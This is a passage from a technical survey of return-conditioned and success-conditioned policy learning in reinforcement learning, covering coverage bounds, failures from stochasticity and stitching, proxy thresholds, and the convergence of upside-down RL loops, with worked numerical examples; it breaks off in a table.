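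*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for policies conditioned on both a return target and a cost target. The bound has the same form as the original, $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+2)H^2$ up to a constant, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the behaviour policy hits both targets in the same episode. This probability may be tiny even if the behaviour policy often hits each target separately. Where safe episodes with high returns are scarce, asking for both can lead the conditioned policy to violate the cost limit.

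### Learning from a finite dataset

So far the data were unlimited. With a finite dataset the trained policy differs from the perfect one, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the resulting loss of average return by

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}.$$

$L$ is the expected training error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct and learned action probabilities. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of the conditioned policy's visit frequency to the behaviour policy's. Return coverage must now hold in every state, not just at the start, so from any state the conditioned policy reaches, the behaviour policy must have earned the return-to-go with probability at least $\alpha$.

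If the set of candidate policies is finite and contains one that fits perfectly, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Wachi and colleagues obtain a faster rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but it applies to very large datasets and assumes, among other things, that a single setting of the network's parameters is best.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) adds a training constraint that the estimated value of the policy's action must rise with the requested return. This leaves fewer candidate policies, which shrinks the finite-data part of the bound. The constraint doesn't change $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so luck is as harmful as before.

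The factor $1/\alpha$ can be enormous even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with four states, in which the first action leads to one of two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing the right action, but the behaviour policy chooses it with probability only 0.1 each time. The worse branch gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy continues there with probability 0.5.

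If the target return $k$ is a whole number below $H/2$, earning it on the better branch takes $k$ correct choices in a row, which has probability $0.1^k$. On the worse branch it takes $2k$, which has probability $0.5^{2k}=0.25^k$. The worse branch is therefore $2.5^k$ times as common among episodes that earned $k$, so the policy is more likely to choose it. Only a target above $H/2$ makes the policy choose the better branch, and the behaviour policy almost never earned that much. With 20 steps, such a return occurs at most once in 20 billion episodes. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with episode length.

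A learner that analyses single transitions needs far less data. It has to see only once or twice that the right action in the better branch gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, and this transition occurs in about one episode in twenty.

In this example, a moderate target requires less data. A return of 3 occurs in just under 1% of episodes, so a few thousand episodes would contain examples of it. A well-trained policy would then earn 3 nearly every time. It would mostly use the worse branch, but that doesn't matter to a user who wants exactly 3. The exponential data requirement applies to users who want more than the behaviour policy normally earned.

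Trained networks showed the same problem in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments with a simulated point moving on a plane. The environment was deterministic, the data were random walks that drifted towards the upper right, and the goal region lay in the centre. In one version, the reward was 1 for each step inside the goal and −1 for each step in a ring around it. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, so hardly any recorded episodes had a positive return. Neither the Decision Transformer nor a simpler return-conditioned network learned to achieve a positive return. Both performed well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

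Asking for a higher return than the data support can also make a policy perform worse. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple return-conditioned network on data from a half-trained running robot. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, targets of 70, 90 and 110 produced scores of 43, 37 and 25. None of the methods they compared scored much above 51 on these data, so all three targets were probably beyond what the behaviour policy had covered.

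### Stitching

"Stitching" means combining good parts of different episodes into a better episode that isn't in the data. Return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data from a deterministic environment.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example in which episodes start in state X or state Y, which can both lead to state Z. In half of the episodes from X, the agent goes to Z and then takes a bad action, and every episode from X returns 0. In the episodes from Y, the agent goes to Z and takes a good action, which gives a reward of 1. An agent starting in X should go to Z and take the good action.

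A command of 1 in state X is undefined, because no episode from X ever returned 1. With a command of 0, the policy goes to Z half the time and arrives with a return-to-go of 0, so it takes the bad action. To take the good action, it would have to start with a command of 0 and switch to 1 on reaching Z, which breaks the consistency assumption. A policy that conditions on its history does even worse, because the history shows that the episode began in X, and no episode from X ever included the good action.

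It matters that two different sources produced these data. If a single behaviour policy had chosen actions based only on the current state, and sometimes took the good action in Z, it would eventually have produced the missing combination from X. The target would then have some coverage, and any failure would be due to a shortage of data.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for policies that see only the current state and the return-to-go. Such a policy learns from triples of state, return-to-go and action. The paper constructs two deterministic environments with different rewards whose datasets yield exactly the same triples, so the learner can't tell the environments apart. In at least one of them, a policy asked for the best possible return misses it by at least 1/2, even though the data include every action in every state. The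 paper also proves a similar failure for Decision Transformers with any length of history, under an assumption about how the network responds to inputs absent from its training data.

The stitched paths in the Decision Transformer's random-walk demonstration are consistent with this, because the model generated its own returns-to-go and could raise its target when it reached a promising state.

Liu and colleagues drop the consistency assumption and, at every step, set the return-to-go to the highest value that any recorded episode achieved from the current state. In a deterministic environment, the resulting policy is at least as good as one with any consistent target. One round may still miss combinations of several episodes. If the trainer also relabels the data repeatedly, replacing each return-to-go with the best that the known continuations allow, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the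 best policy that uses only recorded actions. With this relabeling, the method closely resembles dynamic programming, which also works backwards from the end of the episode.

Zhou and colleagues generate the high-return episodes that the recorded data lacks. They train a model of the environment and a copy of the behaviour policy, run the copy inside the model, and keep only the simulated episodes that beat the best recorded return. They then train a return-conditioned policy on those episodes. In a maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, this policy averaged 91.5 and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2.

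*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) describes the same weakness when the goal is a state to reach instead of a return. As a remedy, it proposes conditioning on the probability of reaching the goal and maximising that probability.

The two repairs for return conditioning both stop the user from usefully asking for a moderate return, because one replaces the command with the highest recorded return and the other discards every episode below the old record. They also make lucky episodes a bigger problem. In the gambling example, the highest recorded return is 5, so Liu and colleagues' rule would choose the high-stakes gamble every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic environments remain an open problem for their method, as do Zhou and colleagues for theirs. Selecting imagined episodes by their return would favour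 those with returns inflated by luck or by errors in the model.

### Compared with dynamic programming and imitating the best

Dynamic programming methods such as Q-learning repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which computes the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. The update averages over random outcomes at each step, so these methods don't require a nearly deterministic environment. They require data that covers individual actions in individual states, whereas return conditioning requires data that covers whole returns. They also don't require the user to know which return is achievable.

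Value-based methods have their own assumptions about the network that represents the values. The network must be able to represent the correct values (realisability). Standard analyses also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the update to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. In supervised learning, a larger network can only improve the best available fit, but Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that a larger class of functions can break Bellman completeness, because the update may carry the added functions outside the class.

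Zhou and colleagues show that, in a family of environments with growing numbers of states, a two-layer return-conditioned network needs only a fixed number of hidden units to represent the optimal policy. A two-layer Q-learning network needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of states. The comparison assumes that the data contain optimal episodes.

The simplest alternative is to sort the episodes by return and imitate the top few per cent, without conditioning on a return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same theorem for this method. The bound again has the form $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+2)H^2$, but it limits the shortfall from the cut-off return, and the coverage $\alpha$ is the chance of earning at least the cut-off. This coverage condition is easier to satisfy. In the earlier example with 100 random choices, the behaviour policy earns exactly 60 in 1.1% of episodes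 and 60 or more in 2.8%.

| | Return conditioning | Imitating the top episodes | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness allowed | very little | very little | any amount |
| What the data must cover | the exact target return | returns above the cut-off | the actions of a good policy, state by state |
| What the network must represent | action probabilities for each return | action probabilities of the best episodes | values, closed under the Bellman update |
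| Rate at which the error bound shrinks with $N$ episodes | $N^{-1/4}$ | $N^{-1/4}$, counting only the episodes kept | $N^{-1/2}$ in principle, $N^{-1/5}$ for a version that can be computed |
| User can choose a return | yes | no | no |

Imitating only the top episodes discards most of the data. A return-conditioned network may learn something useful about the environment from poor episodes, but it has to learn a more complicated function. Its main advantage for this question, shown in the last row of the table, is that it can be asked for a specific return. The cut-off for top episodes sets only a minimum, and the policy may earn far more.

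On standard benchmarks, the results roughly match what the assumptions suggest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did better on most datasets, and by a wide margin in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot had to combine parts of many aimless episodes. The Decision Transformer did better when trained on 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, dynamic programming's performance recovered.

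## What imitating successful episodes optimizes

Return conditioning belongs to a wider family of methods that keep the episodes that went well and train a policy to imitate them. For example, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a standard way to train language-model agents, which is to let a model attempt many tasks, discard the failures and fine-tune on the rest. These methods find the best policy only under strict conditions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo shows that when those conditions fail, the methods with perfect training still make a cautious improvement on the behaviour policy, provided that "success" means what the user wants.

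### One round of success conditioning

Suppose every episode ends in success or failure. The success-conditioned policy takes each action as often as the behaviour policy $\beta$ took it, in the same state, in episodes that went on to succeed:

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=P_\beta(a\mid s,\text{success})=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$, with the behaviour policy making every later choice. If success means that the return was exactly $g$, the formula gives the perfectly trained return-conditioned policy.

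An action that succeeds twice as often as the average doubles its probability, and an action with an average success rate keeps the probability it had. So conditioning changes the policy only as far as the available actions differ in their chances of success. Russo measures that difference by the action-influence, which is the variance of $Q$ over the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the squared mean:

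$$\mathcal I(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}.$$

It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if the choice of action makes no difference.

A slot machine with two arms shows how little can happen. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of episodes. Of the successes, 49.5% came from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one. The conditioned policy adopts those shares, and its success rate is

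$$0.495^2+0.505^2=0.50005.$$

Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. Conditioning has closed 1% of the gap, even with unlimited data.

The action-influence here is 0.0001, which is also the relative improvement (0.00005 divided by 0.5). This is no coincidence. The formula for $\pi_+$ changes each action's probability by the fraction $A(s,a)/V(s)$, where $A=Q-V$ is the advantage. The average square of those fractions is the action-influence. It is also, by definition, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies,

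$$\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_+(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a\mid s)},$$

which measures how far the policy has moved. Averaging the advantage over the new policy's actions gives the same number again, once divided by $V(s)$. So in every state

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\beta)=\mathcal I(s).$$

The left-hand side is the relative gain from taking one action from the new policy and then going back to the old one. Following the new policy throughout gains at least as much, because the later choices improve too. The chance of success therefore rises by at least the fraction $\mathcal I(s)$ from every state, and it never falls. The proof doesn't need a nearly deterministic environment.

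### A trust region sized by the data

Trust-region methods such as TRPO improve a policy in limited steps. They estimate how much a change would help and cap its size, because the estimate is reliable only near the old policy. The usual estimate is

$$L(\pi)=\sum_s d_\beta(s)\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)],$$

where $d_\beta(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the behaviour policy. It ignores the fact that a new policy will visit different states.

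Russo proves that success conditioning solves a problem of exactly this type. Among all policies that satisfy

$$\sum_s d^+_\beta(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)\ \le\ \sum_s d^+_\beta(s)\,\mathcal I(s),$$

the success-conditioned policy has the largest $L$. The weights $d^+_\beta(s)$ count visits in successful episodes only. The proof is an application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Given a budget of squared relative changes, the best way to spend it is to change each action's probability in proportion to its advantage, and Bayes' rule already does that.

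In TRPO, an engineer chooses the cap on how far the policy can move. Here the action-influence in the data sets the cap, which equals the distance that conditioning moves the policy. The theorem shows that no other policy within that distance has a larger estimated gain. But because the cap matches the policy's own move, the theorem gives no reason to think the distance is a good one, and in the two-armed example it is far too short. Chi-squared divergence also penalizes shifting probability onto actions that the behaviour policy rarely took.

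Repeating the update can make up for its small steps. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated exact conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. They also show that the same update improves the policy when expected returns from ordinary non-negative rewards replace the success probabilities. Convergence can be slow. In the two-armed example, each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so it takes 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%. Each round also needs the success rates of the latest policy.

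Another remedy exaggerates a single step. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, sample actions in proportion to

$$\beta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)^w,$$

where ordinary conditioning is the case $w=1$. In a one-step task, a weight of $w$ gives the same policy as $w$ rounds of conditioning, with no new data. In simulated tasks where the command was a goal to reach, a weight of 3 usually beat a weight of 1, in one large maze by 30% success to 4%. Too large a weight has its own risk. *π\*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot controller conditioned on whether an action has a high advantage, warns that strong guidance can push actions to the edge of what the data contain and make the robot aggressive.

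### How the guarantee fits with the luck problem

Conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy, though lucky episodes can leave it far below the best possible return. In the earlier example where the behaviour policy rarely took the good action, a command of 1 averaged only 0.5, but this was still 25 times the behaviour policy's own average of 0.0198. Lucky successes kept the bad action in use. They couldn't raise its probability relative to the good action's, because conditioning multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to its true chance of success.

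The answer also depends on what counts as success. If a user commands a return of $g$ and wants exactly $g$, the success signal matches the goal. The guarantee then means that in any environment, however random, a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy achieves $g$ at least as often as the behaviour policy did.

That floor is low if the target was rare in the data, and it doesn't limit the size of the misses. In the gambling example, commanding a return of 5 triples the chance of getting exactly 5, but the average distance from 5 grows from about 7.2 to 10.

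Russo describes a success label that suits a user who wants the highest average return, which using an exact return as the success signal does not. Every return is rescaled to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and the episode is labeled a success with probability $Y$. The chance of success then equals the expected rescaled return, so the guarantee applies to the average return. With these labels, the average payoff in the gambling example would rise modestly, from −2.17 to −1.69.

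### Return thresholds as a proxy

Engineers usually count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a set threshold. *T²PO* (2026), for instance, prepares language-model agents for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on episodes whose final score exceeds a preset value. Using a threshold replaces the original objective with a proxy, the probability that the return exceeds the threshold.

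Russo works out exactly what the replacement costs or gains in each state. Write $\tilde{\ }$ for quantities that use the proxy label. The true one-step improvement from proxy conditioning, divided by the improvement from faithful labels, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}(s)}{\mathcal I(s)}}\;\times\;\operatorname{Corr}_{a\sim\beta}\big(A(s,a),\tilde A(s,a)\big).$$

The square root is large if the proxy separates actions more sharply than the return does, and the correlation is high if the actions that do well on the proxy also do well on the true objective. A proxy can therefore work better than the faithful label, but it does harm if the correlation is negative.

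His example has 100 slot-machine arms, which the behaviour policy pulls equally often. Ninety-nine have an average return of 0.5, but their individual returns cluster near 0 and near 1, more strongly in some arms than in others. The remaining, special arm averages 0.9 and almost always returns close to that. The returns follow beta distributions, with parameters 18 and 2 for the special arm and two equal parameters, drawn between 0.3 and 0.7, for each ordinary arm. Because every ordinary arm has the same average, a policy's average return depends only on how often it pulls the special arm.

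Russo plots the results against the threshold. Calculating a few cases from these distributions gives the following figures.

| Success label | Square-root factor | Correlation | Share of pulls on the special arm | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 5.7 | −0.18 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

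The special arm exceeds a threshold of 0.8 in 92% of pulls, compared with about 30% for an ordinary arm. The proxy exaggerates the special arm's superiority, which makes the gain 2.6 times that of the faithful label. At a threshold of 0.99, the special arm succeeds in only 1.5% of pulls and the most volatile ordinary arms in about 14%, so the conditioned policy shifts from the best arm to the volatile ones. The gain changes sign at a threshold of about 0.97.

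These figures also show a weakness in Russo's suggestion that, since improvement equals policy change, one can check how much a newly trained policy has improved by measuring how far it has moved. This requires no new episodes, only the two policies' action probabilities in states from successful episodes. But with the threshold of 0.99, the policy moves about 32 times as far, in chi-squared divergence, as it does with faithful labels, and it gets worse. The distance measures improvement on the proxy, so it is evidence about the real objective only if someone has already checked that the two agree.

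Ranking episodes instead of setting a fixed threshold leads to a milder version of the problem. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) trains agents by drawing small batches of stored episodes and imitating the best few in each. In a test with a good arm averaging 10 and a distractor averaging 0, the learner preferred the good arm until the distractor's returns became very variable, and eventually chose among the arms at random. This happens because a sufficiently noisy arm beats a steady one in about half of all comparisons, whatever their averages. Ranking limits the bias because the size of a win has no effect. The method matched standard reinforcement learning on a box-pushing puzzle and a question-answering task with a search tool, so the bias need not matter much in practice.

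### Language models and random tools

Even with a faithful label, luck affects which situations appear in the training data. The expected number of visits to a state in successful episodes is

$$d^+_\beta(s)=\frac{V(s)}{\rho}\,d_\beta(s),$$

where $\rho$ is the behaviour policy's overall success rate. Promising states are over-represented, including those that the agent reached by luck. The conditioned policy can't repeat that luck, so its own visits $d_{\pi_+}(s)$ follow a different distribution.

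This does no harm to a policy that has learned the right action probabilities in every state. A real network makes errors, however, and the training loss measures them only in states from successful episodes. Let $\Delta$ be the network's excess loss per episode on that data. Russo proves that its success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}},\qquad M=\max_s\frac{d_{\pi_+}(s)}{d^+_\beta(s)}.$$

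(The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses the form given here.) The distribution-shift factor $M$ is large if the deployed policy often visits states that were rare among the successful episodes.

Suppose an agent begins each task with a web search, which times out half the time. The behaviour policy completes 90% of tasks after a normal result and 10% after a timeout. Only a tenth of the successful episodes then contain a timeout, so the agent trains on few examples of the harder case. The deployed agent will still face a timeout in half of its episodes, so $M=0.5/0.1=5$. With an excess loss of 0.02, this raises the bound on the error in the success rate from 10 percentage points to 22.

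Ordinary text generation doesn't have this problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment appends it. The only randomness in generating the text is the policy's choice of tokens, which the conditioned policy reproduces with the right probabilities. Visits in successful episodes therefore match the conditioned policy's visits exactly, and $M=1$. This holds even with an erratic grader, because it makes the labels noisier but doesn't affect how the environment appends tokens.

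The argument no longer holds when users or tools contribute to the text. A user may reply differently to the same question, and a search engine may return different pages for the same query. Helpful users and working tools are then overrepresented in successful episodes. For example, *Marathoner* (2026) had a teacher model attempt 53,000 tasks using three different agent programs, kept the 40,820 episodes that passed every automated test, and fine-tuned another model on them. The teacher had network access throughout, so the same tool call could return different results. It is unclear how far $M$ exceeds 1 in such data, since that depends on how often the network changed the outcome. The guarantee of improvement also applies only relative to the teacher, whose successes the other model is imitating.

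### Several commands at once

All of these guarantees compare the conditioned policy with the policy that produced the data, which is a problem when that policy was itself following commands. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that a policy that already obeys several commands can get worse at all of them when retrained on its own episodes.

A small example with two possible returns shows how. Action $a$ returns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and action $b$ returns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The current policy takes $a$ when the user asks for 1 and $b$ when the user asks for 0, which is the best anyone can do, and it hits either target 60% of the time. Suppose the user gives both commands equally often, and the trainer then pools the episodes and labels each with the return it actually earned. Of the episodes that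 returned 1, 60% used $a$ and 40% used $b$. A policy trained on them and asked for 1 now succeeds with probability

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52,$$

a fall of 13%. The same happens with the command for 0.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the method into two steps. Pooling the episodes averages the policies for the different commands into one. Here, that average policy takes each action half of the time and hits either target 50% of the time. Conditioning then improves it from 50% to 52%. Russo's guarantee holds for the conditioning step, but the averaging step loses more than conditioning can recover. The loss also happens to be about 13% in their own example, which has two tasks and a continuous range of actions.

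Averaging across commands does the most harm when the commands call for different actions in the same states. It does no harm when they lead the agent to different states, and it can help when they call for similar actions. A user who cares about only one command can avoid averaging by collecting new episodes under that command alone. Repeated exact conditioning then finds the best policy for that command.

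To handle several commands, Eysenbach and colleagues also train a network to imitate the pooled data without any command. They divide the conditioned policy's probabilities by this network's to get the relative chances of success, then use these to reweight the old policy separately for each command. In the example above, the old policy never took $b$ when asked for 1, so the reweighted policy doesn't either, and it keeps its 60%. For their proof of convergence, they also discard episodes that would have been much more or less likely under the command used to relabel them, but they skip this step in their experiments.

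On standard goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement from the correction was only 3%. It rose to 149% when they altered the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and to 62% when they did the same with goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may happen to be easy for the uncorrected method because the data in those tasks are spread almost evenly over actions and goals.

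## What happens when the policy trains on its own episodes

Eysenbach and colleagues showed that a single round of retraining on pooled episodes can lower a policy's success rate. Upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to retrain repeatedly. The agent receives a command, acts, relabels the episode with what it actually achieved, and trains on the result. In a deterministic environment, this loop finds a policy that carries out every achievable command, but with even a little randomness it can settle on a worse policy than necessary. The loss in performance is greatest for commands that the agent rarely receives during training.

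### The loop as a recursion

In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the agent draws new commands after each round from a range that begins at the mean return of its best episodes so far and ends one standard deviation above it. The agent explores by aiming for slightly higher returns than it usually gets.

To analyse the loop, suppose that each round collects unlimited data and that training fits them perfectly. A command $(h,g)$ asks for outcome $g$ after $h$ steps. The outcome can be a state to reach, or a return if the state includes a running total of the reward. If $\pi_n$ is the policy after $n$ rounds, then

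$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s,h,g)=\frac{\bar\pi_n(a\mid s,h)\;\bar Q_n(g\mid s,h,a)}{\sum_{a'}\bar\pi_n(a'\mid s,h)\;\bar Q_n(g\mid s,h,a')}.$$

Here $\bar\pi_n(a\mid s,h)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ at the start of recorded $h$-step stretches from state $s$, whatever command it was following. $\bar Q_n$ is the fraction of those stretches that ended in $g$.

Pooling the episodes averages the old policy's responses to all commands, so the command $g$ appears only in $\bar Q_n$. Differences in how the new policy responds to different commands come only from the outcomes.

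### A counterexample with two states

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) uses this recursion to show that the loop can fail to find the best policy. Its example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. The agent starts in state 0 and takes one action, which leads to the state with the same number with probability $p$ and to the other state otherwise. Half of the commands are to end in state 0, and half are to end in state 1. For any $p$ above one half, the best policy takes the action with the same number as the requested state and succeeds with probability $p$.

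Suppose that the first policy is either this best one or a uniformly random one. Over the two commands together, it takes each action half of the time. The factor $\bar\pi_n$ then cancels, and what remains is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid g)=P(g\mid a).$$

The new policy takes the right action with probability $p$ instead of always. It too takes each action half the time overall, so every later round produces the same policy. Its success rate is $p^2+(1-p)^2$.

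| $p$ | Best possible success rate | Success rate from round 1 onward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is greatest at $p=0.75$. It is zero when the actions are fully reliable and when $p=0.5$, where they make no difference. In simulations with 10,000 episodes per round, the results changed only by sampling noise after the first round. So the policy here converges immediately, though to the wrong policy, despite the word "diverge" in the title. A starting policy that favors one action converges to the same result, provided it sometimes takes each action, but at $p=0.6$ the imbalance shrinks by only about 4% per round once it is small.

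Štrupl and colleagues also prove a more general result about states with one step left and two commands that share no best action. If every action has some chance of producing either outcome, the loop can't converge to the best policy. Because the two sets of best actions don't overlap, the average policy can't give both sets more than half of its probability. For at least one command, $\bar Q_n$ would have to eliminate the wrong actions by itself, which it can do only if those actions never produce the requested outcome.

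Paster and colleagues had published an earlier counterexample in 2020.

### Why a lower bound on success is not enough

These results were a surprise partly because a related method came with an encouraging theorem. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the same loop with a state to reach as its command and a fixed number of steps. They proved that its training objective is part of a lower bound on the success rate $J(\pi)$:

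$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)-4T(T-1)\,d^2+C.$$

$J_{\text{GCSL}}$ is the average log-probability the policy gives the recorded actions under their relabelled goals, and $T$ is the number of steps. $d$ is the largest total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1), over all states and commands, between the new policy and the one that collected the data. $C$ doesn't depend on the new policy.

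Raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. In the two-state example $T=1$, so the penalty term is zero and training maximizes the bound. Suppose the best policy collected the data, with $p=0.6$. Some of its episodes missed their target, and relabelling turns them into examples of the wrong action for the state they reached. The best policy gives those actions probability zero, so its training objective, and therefore the bound, is minus infinity. Retraining raises the bound to a finite number but lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.52.

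The penalty also grows quickly with episode length. At 50 steps, it exceeds 1, the entire range of possible success rates, once $d$ is above about 0.01. The penalty would disappear if the policies converged, but Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that convergence is hard to prove. The two-state loop does converge, but the result is still not optimal.

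### Deterministic and nearly deterministic environments

The 2025 paper examines why the loop nevertheless works well on many benchmarks. In a deterministic environment, if the starting policy gives every action some probability, the policy is optimal after one round for every achievable command that can arise. This is because, as in offline training, every action recorded with outcome $g$ can lead to $g$ again. Later rounds may change how the policy divides its choices among equally good actions, but they can't reintroduce bad ones.

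This leaves the loop with nothing to improve after the first round, because unlimited data from a policy that tries everything already contain every possible episode. A real agent starts with a few thousand mostly poor episodes and has to explore to find others. The theory leaves out this benefit of the loop but includes the harm that relabelling can do.

Štrupl and colleagues prove that in nearly deterministic environments, the success rate after any fixed number of rounds is close to the best possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave a guarantee of this kind for a single pass over offline data, and the newer result extends that kind of guarantee to later rounds. Štrupl and colleagues don't specify how close to deterministic the environment must be, and the requirement may become stricter with every round.

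#### Policies that jump

The policy can change more abruptly than its success rate. From the second round onward, an arbitrarily small change in the environment can change the policy by a large amount, even when the environment is close to deterministic.

Suppose, for example, that actions $a$ and $b$ both return 0, and that half of the commands ask for 0 and half ask for 1, which neither action can achieve. Now suppose instead that $a$ returns 1 once in a million episodes. Every episode labelled 1 used $a$, so after one round the policy always takes $a$ when asked for 1. When asked for 0, it still chooses about evenly, so over all commands it takes $a$ three quarters of the time. The next round trains on these episodes, nearly all of which return 0, so the policy then also takes $a$ three quarters of the time when asked for 0. If $b$ had been the action that occasionally returned 1, that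 share would be one quarter.

The jump is harmless here because either action fulfils the command of 0. Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that, near deterministic environments, the policy may jump between equally good actions without causing a jump in the success rate.

Some random environments lack this protection. In a modified example, $a$ returns 0 in 60% of episodes and $b$ in 40%, and both otherwise return 2. After two rounds from a uniformly random start, the success rate for a command of 0 is 0.57 if $a$ has the rare exception and 0.48 if $b$ has it. With no exception, the rate is 0.53 if the policy chooses evenly between $a$ and $b$ for the command that no data cover. An agent that keeps commanding returns it cannot achieve, as exploring agents do, may therefore change how it responds to commands it could have fulfilled.

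#### A random walk on three positions

One of the 2025 paper's example environments is a random walk among three positions. The paper measures randomness by $\delta$, the total absolute difference between the actual transition probabilities and those of a deterministic environment. This is twice the probability of an unusual transition, so at $\delta=0.25$ moves have their usual result at least seven times in eight.

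At that level the success rate rises sharply in the first few rounds and then slowly declines. Across the noise levels and starting policies tested, the success rate peaked in roughly the first to third round, so the policy after 100 rounds may be worse than the one after two. With less noise the loop improved on the starting policy, but with a lot of noise it made performance worse.

#### What happens in the limit

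It is unknown whether the loop always converges, so Štrupl and colleagues bound every policy that the loop could keep returning to. Their bounds hold if every achievable combination of state and command that the agent can encounter also occurs as a starting point, or if each such combination has only one best action.

Under the first condition, let $x_n$ be the probability that the policy takes one of the best actions. The proof shows that, once the policy is accurate enough at later steps,

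$$x_{n+1}\ \ge\ \frac{x_n}{x_n+\gamma},$$

and repeating this inequality pushes $x_n$ up to at least $1-\gamma$ in the long run. For a one-step task,

$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,c},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of an unusual transition and $c$ is the share of episodes that begin with the rarest combination of state and command.

In the two-state example, $c=\tfrac12$. With $p=0.99$, the bound guarantees the right action 98% of the time, and the true figure is 99%. With $p=0.9$, it guarantees 75%, and the true figure is 90%. With $p=0.75$, it guarantees nothing. The bound is much weaker for longer tasks. In a small grid world, it worsened quickly once $\delta$ rose above about 0.00001, or five unusual transitions in a million. The bounds show that the loop's errors disappear as the randomness does, but they are far too loose to certify a real system.

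### The Online Decision Transformer

To imitate the randomness that the Online Decision Transformer keeps in its actions, Štrupl and colleagues mix each new policy with a uniformly random one:

$$\pi_{n+1}\ \leftarrow\ (1-u)\,\pi_{n+1}+\frac{u}{|\mathcal A|},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $u$ is the share of random choices. The real algorithm constrains the entropy of its actions instead, stores old episodes and learns from limited data, so the results describe a simplified relative of it.

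With this mixing, neither special condition is necessary. In any finite, nearly deterministic environment, the long-run policies stay close to the best ones that the mixing allows. Random actions help because they keep the agent visiting every state it can reach, so it keeps collecting data from all of them.

They also reduce accuracy. With $u=0.1$ and four actions, only one of them right, the policy can take the right action at most 92.5% of the time. If a task needs 50 right actions in a row, the policy succeeds in at most about 2% of episodes. A smaller $u$ makes this loss smaller, but the guarantee then requires the environment to be even closer to deterministic.

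### A fixed target while the data change

A user who wants a moderate return would presumably keep the same target while the agent collects more data. Under the recursion, the result depends heavily on what else the agent is asked to do in the meantime.

Suppose a "low" action returns 50 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, and a "high" action does the reverse. The user wants 50, but only 5% of the training commands are for 50 and the other 95% are for 100. The agent starts by acting at random. The middle column below shows the results of the recursion, and the right-hand column shows the results when the agent trains only on episodes that achieved the commanded return.

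| Round | Success at 50, training on all episodes | Success at 50, training only on episodes that met their command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
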